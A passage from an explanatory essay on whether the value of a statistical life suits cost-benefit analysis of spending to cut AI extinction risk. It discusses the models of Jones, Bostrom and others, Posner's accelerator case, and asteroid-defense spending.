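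Both results rest on values of life other than the official VSL. Jones adjusts his model so that a life is worth $10 million, which makes each of 40 remaining years worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set welfare at zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk-aversion parameter of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, nearly 100 times as much as in Jones's model. Current consumption provides 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above 0.5%. The 0.28% limit therefore assumes a value of life far above any that US agencies use.

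In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays in launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because about 170,000 people die every day and it might prevent most of those deaths. His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if it succeeds in stopping aging. Under these assumptions, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

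The 97% figure comes from a calculation of average life expectancy, and Bostrom does not present it as an acceptable risk. His fuller models allow for discounting, for the declining value of each extra year of life, and for safety research that lowers the risk over time. In these models, the best choice is usually to wait a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of them, it is best to pause briefly once the system exists, when researchers can test it directly. Bostrom counts only people alive now, and he warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into military programs.

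A delay to AI and a safety budget can be compared by how much each must cut the risk of extinction to break even. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a one-year delay must cut extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points to save as many current lives as are lost by waiting. The VSL doesn't affect this result because it applies equally to the lives saved and lost. Spending 1% of US GDP for one year costs about $850 a person, which at a VSL of $10 million breaks even with a cut of only 0.0085 percentage points. The assumption that AI would prevent every death is extreme, since new treatments take years to test and distribute. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the delay breaks even at about 0.08 percentage points, still roughly nine times the cut required to justify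 the spending.

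## Testing whether the figure holds for catastrophe and extinction

All of these estimates multiply a reduction in risk by a VSL that economists derived mostly from ordinary dangers at work. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* reports that a typical policy changes each person's yearly risk of death by roughly 1 in 10,000. The chance of dying in an AI catastrophe may be a hundred or a thousand times larger, and billions of other people would die too.

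### Large risks and limited budgets

People would run out of money if they kept paying for larger cuts in risk at the rate the VSL implies. At a VSL of $10 million, each person would pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk of death, which is more than most people have. Cardoso and Dahis, in *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions*, attribute this unrealistic result to holding the VSL constant when the change in risk is large.

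A worked example shows how quickly the error grows. Suppose a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and utility is a constant minus one over consumption, so that each further cut in spending hurts more than the last. Set one year's consumption at 1. Giving up a share s of it costs 1/(1 − s) − 1 units of utility, which simplifies to s/(1 − s). Removing a risk p of death gains 180p units. The most the person would pay is the share at which the cost equals the gain:

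s = 180p / (1 + 180p)

| Risk removed | VSL multiplication, % of a year's consumption | Most the person would pay, % | Payment per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 15 | $8.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 180 | 64 | $3.6 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,800 | 95 | $0.5 million |

The last column assumes consumption of $56,000 a year. Under the formula, the percentage by which multiplication overstates the payment equals the result of the multiplication as a percentage of a year's consumption. If multiplication gives 18% of a year's consumption, the result is 18% too high. If it gives 180%, the result is 180% too high, or nearly three times the correct payment.

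The formula comes from *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020), which estimated how much consumption Americans would give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. At a death rate of 0.81%, multiplying the death rate by the VSL gave 70.5% of a year's consumption, while the exact calculation gave 41.3%. The choice of method can also change which policy looks best. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* (Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues, 2023) modeled a program of regular Covid testing. When the VSL fell with the size of the risk reduction, the best program tested people about every other day and had net benefits of 24.7% of GDP. With a constant VSL, the best program tested people nearly every day and had net benefits of 72.7% of GDP.

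Even the exact figures may be too high. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated that a person with an income of $60,000 would pay about $48,600 to remove a 1-in-100 risk of dying that year. He found this implausible because a typical household at that income spends $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. People may limit how much of their income they spend on safety, or the theory may be right and they would spend nearly everything. There is little direct evidence on large risks. But in one survey that Hammitt cites, people who imagined having a fatal disease valued an increase in their chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

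Spreading the payment over several years raises the limit. Over ten years, ignoring discounting, the 180 in the formula becomes 18. A person would then pay about 15% of consumption a year to remove a 1% risk, or $85,000 in total, which is not far below the $100,000 that multiplication gives. For a 10% risk, the person would pay 64% a year, and multiplication still gives a total that is far too high.

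Most of the published estimates stay within the range where the figure holds, because its accuracy depends on how much risk a program removes. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, each American's risk falls by 0.055 percentage points, and multiplying the value of a statistical life by that reduction overstates the benefit by about 7% even if people pay within a single year. In their preferred case, the overstatement is 58% if people pay within a year but only 6% if they pay over ten years. Shulman's $1.3 quadrillion for the loss of all Americans is more than 40 times US GDP, so it can't be an amount that anyone would pay. It is still acceptable as a step in his calculation, because he then multiplies it by a 1-in-600 reduction in risk.

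Jones's rough figure of $100,000 a person is outside the range unless people pay over many years. His full model has a problem of scale, but it accounts for limited budgets. For the baseline, Jones got 40% of GDP from a linear approximation, which he rejected because the result was too large for the approximation to hold. The exact solution was 15.8%. Growiec and Prettner also calculate payments directly from utility, so the payments can't exceed 100% of consumption.

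A high starting risk by itself changes the figure little. People who will probably die anyway have less reason to save their money, so they would pay more for a given cut in risk. But by Hammitt's formula, a person facing a 10% risk would pay at most 11% more for a small cut than someone facing almost no risk.

Limited budgets also mean analysts can't value several catastrophes separately and add up the results. In the example above, a person would pay 64% of a year's consumption to remove one 1% risk, but only 78%, not 129%, to remove two. Jones cites work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck that uses the VSL to estimate the gains from avoiding catastrophes.

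### Very small probabilities

Some of the AI estimates depend on tiny changes in risk. For example, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it cuts risk by 1 in 131,000. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 2004 that the usual VSL is far too high for very small risks. He was assessing a particle accelerator on Long Island that some people feared could destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reconstructs his calculation.

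Posner started from wage-risk evidence of about $5 million a life. He reasoned that since people might demand an infinite sum to accept a 1-in-2 chance of death, the payment they demand for very small risks might fall faster than the risk, perhaps to zero. He therefore used $50,000 a life. For 6 billion people that comes to $300 trillion, which he doubled to allow for future generations and then discounted to $500 trillion. With a 1-in-10-million chance each year that the accelerator would cause a disaster, the expected loss over ten years was $500 million. The accelerator's benefits of $2.1 billion exceeded its other costs by $400 million, so including the expected loss left a net cost of $100 million.

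Johnson, a law professor, replied that "dead is dead" and that a life is worth the same whether a person dies from a likely accident or an unlikely one. If people pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks, he thought, they are being irrational, and cost-benefit analysis should correct the mistake rather than repeat it. Restoring the $5 million value per life raises the value of 6 billion lives to $30 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. At Posner's odds, the expected loss is then about $30 billion, and the accelerator fails the cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

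The standard theory supports Johnson's number. In the table above, the payment per expected death prevented levels off as the risk shrinks and doesn't fall toward zero. Surveys don't support Posner either. In one that Hammitt describes, people would pay an average of $49 to remove a 1-in-10 risk of salmonella poisoning and $13 to remove a risk a million times smaller. Payment fell far less than the risk did, which is the opposite of what Posner expected. But this result is probably weak evidence of what people want. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that the risks in many surveys are too small to mean anything to the people answering.

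Without better evidence, the full VSL is the more reasonable choice for small cuts in risk. Johnson's argument goes too far for large cuts, where people rationally pay less per unit of risk because their money is limited. The choice matters a great deal for AI because dividing the VSL by 100, as Posner did, would raise the break-even point for the $10 billion of AI work from 0.00076 to 0.076 percentage points.

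Johnson thought the method was still flawed with a corrected figure. When he included future people up to the time the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, the loss came to $3.87 septillion. He also noted that American tort law awards no damages for death itself, which would make the loss zero. He accepted that there are good arguments for putting a money value on lives in ordinary regulation, but thought they did not apply to extinction.

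### Deaths that people dread, and deaths that come together

If people pay more to avoid particularly frightening deaths, the official VSL could be too low for an AI catastrophe. Cancer is the best-studied case. The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2011) found that some studies showed people would pay more to reduce the risk of fatal cancer than to reduce other fatal risks, while other good studies found no difference. EPA had proposed a provisional 50% premium for cancer, and the board told it to refine the figure before using it.

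Hammitt reports larger differences for some other dangers. In one study, the value people placed on preventing a death varied by a factor of five across kinds of death, and was higher for those they dreaded more. A survey in Taiwan during the 2003 SARS epidemic produced VSLs of $3 million to $12 million, compared with roughly $1.5 million to $2.2 million for lung disease and lung cancer two years earlier. Hammitt leaves open whether the higher values reflected considered judgment or panic.

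Dread is different from the number of people who die at once. A policy problem that will certainly kill ten people and one with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 have the same expected deaths, but the second is more catastrophic. Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed 19 studies of such choices and found that people almost always preferred the more catastrophic option, which Hammitt takes to imply a lower VSL for catastrophes. This may be because people prefer to share a common fate, or because they are willing to gamble when every option involves a loss. Other evidence supports this finding. People in one study valued preventing a death on the subway 1.5 times as much as preventing one on the road, but they did so because passengers have less control, not because a subway accident can kill many people.

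These studies involved far fewer deaths than a global catastrophe would, so they can't establish how much people would value preventing one. They do weaken the assumption that preventing a death must be worth more when many people would die at once. Uncertainty about the odds is also a weak reason for a higher value. People who dislike unknown odds may pay more to reduce an uncertain risk, but Hammitt notes that this need not hold when they are also unsure whether the protection works. Both uncertainties apply to AI safety spending. An analyst could reasonably test a doubled VSL, but the main estimate should use the official one.

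### Whether extinction is more than the sum of the deaths

A sum of VSLs counts only people who are alive to pay for their own safety. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that counting only these people misses most of what is lost in extinction. He compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. For people alive now, the difference between peace and 99% dying is much larger than the difference between 99% and everyone dying. But if all generations count equally, Parfit thought the second difference was larger, because extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. On this view, the VSL total is only a minimum estimate of the loss from extinction.

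Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question the assumption that humanity would recover from a catastrophe short of extinction. If natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus believed, it eventually recovers. In other standard models it may not. For example, if a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages and wealth per person stay the same, so the survivors have no new economic reason to have more children, and the population could remain smaller permanently. A catastrophe that kills most people could then also prevent most future lives. Counting future generations would raise the value of preventing both kinds of disaster, and an extra premium for extinction alone would depend on a forecast of how births respond.

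Johnson observed that nobody would be left to grieve after a sudden extinction. This is a reason to use a lower VSL, but only slightly lower, because the VSL mostly measures what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

### What governments spend on asteroids

Actual spending is another test of the figure. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, the economist Chevalier agreed that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but doubted that the VSL reflects what countries will pay to avoid extinction. Safer cars and vaccines mainly protect the people who pay for them, whereas preventing extinction protects everyone, so she looked at asteroid defense, where one country's spending also protects the rest of the world.

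In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier put the total cost generously at $3 billion. She estimated the risk of an asteroid fatal to the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million a year and guessed that the program had halved it. Over ten years that is a cut of 1.2 in 100,000, which for 340 million Americans means about 4,080 expected lives:

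$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million a life

Jones's equivalent is $7.5 million, ten times as much. He gets it by reducing the $10 million VSL to allow for the ten years before the danger arrives. Chevalier listed several reasons why her figure might be too low. Early spending may have achieved more than later spending would, DART may have worked better than its planners expected, and monitoring has continuing costs. She thought spending was probably still low after allowing for these.

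Her figure also counts all 340 million Americans as dying in every impact, although about 40% of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy only a city. Using only the larger asteroids, which might end civilization, raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. The guess that the program halved the risk matters even more. If the program removed a tenth of the risk from large asteroids, the value would be $6.2 million, close to Jones's. Chevalier assumed that the reduction was permanent but counted only ten years of it, and counting a longer period would lower the value.

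She offered two readings of the low spending. People may regard extinction as less costly than the sum of individual deaths, or they may be willing to pay a lot to prevent it but find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and so put little pressure on governments to spend more. In a 2023 Pew survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults said NASA should not work on asteroid defense, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, describes the $750,000 as a revealed social preference, which favors the first reading.

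The second seems more likely. Congress set the goal in 2005, but serious deflection work did not begin until 2015, and annual spending has since reached about $300 million. The value Americans place on survival is unlikely to have changed that much in the meantime. Countries also have a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, roughly in line with its lower VSL, but Chevalier found that other countries spend almost nothing. She expects this to be worse for AI, because if one country holds back its AI industry, others may speed up theirs to take the profits.

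Even if $0.75 million were the right VSL, some AI spending would pass a cost-benefit test. The $10 billion of AI work would break even if it cut AI risk by about 0.014 percentage points, which is 1.4% of the AI risk in an average decade on Ord's figures. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion program would fail in their cautious case, where it passes only if the VSL is at least $4.3 million.

### A yardstick for comparing rules

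Critics of these calculations also object that the VSL was never meant for this purpose. It helps an agency apply the same standard to different safety rules, but it doesn't describe how much a government will pay to save a life. Governments may spend far more than the VSL per person to free a few hostages, and they pass up cheap ways to save people from disease.

The best reply is that the VSL is a yardstick, and officials should use it consistently. If the Department of Transportation approves a level crossing that saves lives at $10 million each, while the government rejects an AI program that would save lives in the same population at $1 million each, the government will save fewer lives for its money. This argument doesn't depend on $14.2 million being the true worth of a life, or on extinction costing quadrillions of dollars. It does depend on a believable estimate of the lives saved,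 and the estimate for the crossing is much more believable than the one for the AI program.

A consistent analysis would also compare the AI work with cheaper ways of saving lives. Some charities working in poor countries can save a life for roughly $5,000. If that price held for a much larger budget, $10 billion would save 2 million people. To save as many worldwide, the AI work would have to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points, which is about 4% of the AI risk in an average decade on Ord's figures. That is more than 50 times the cut needed to pass the official test.

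A donor who values all lives equally should use the higher threshold. A US agency following OMB's rules compares the program's cost with its benefits to Americans, so the program can pass even if a cheaper one exists abroad. The government could also fund both.
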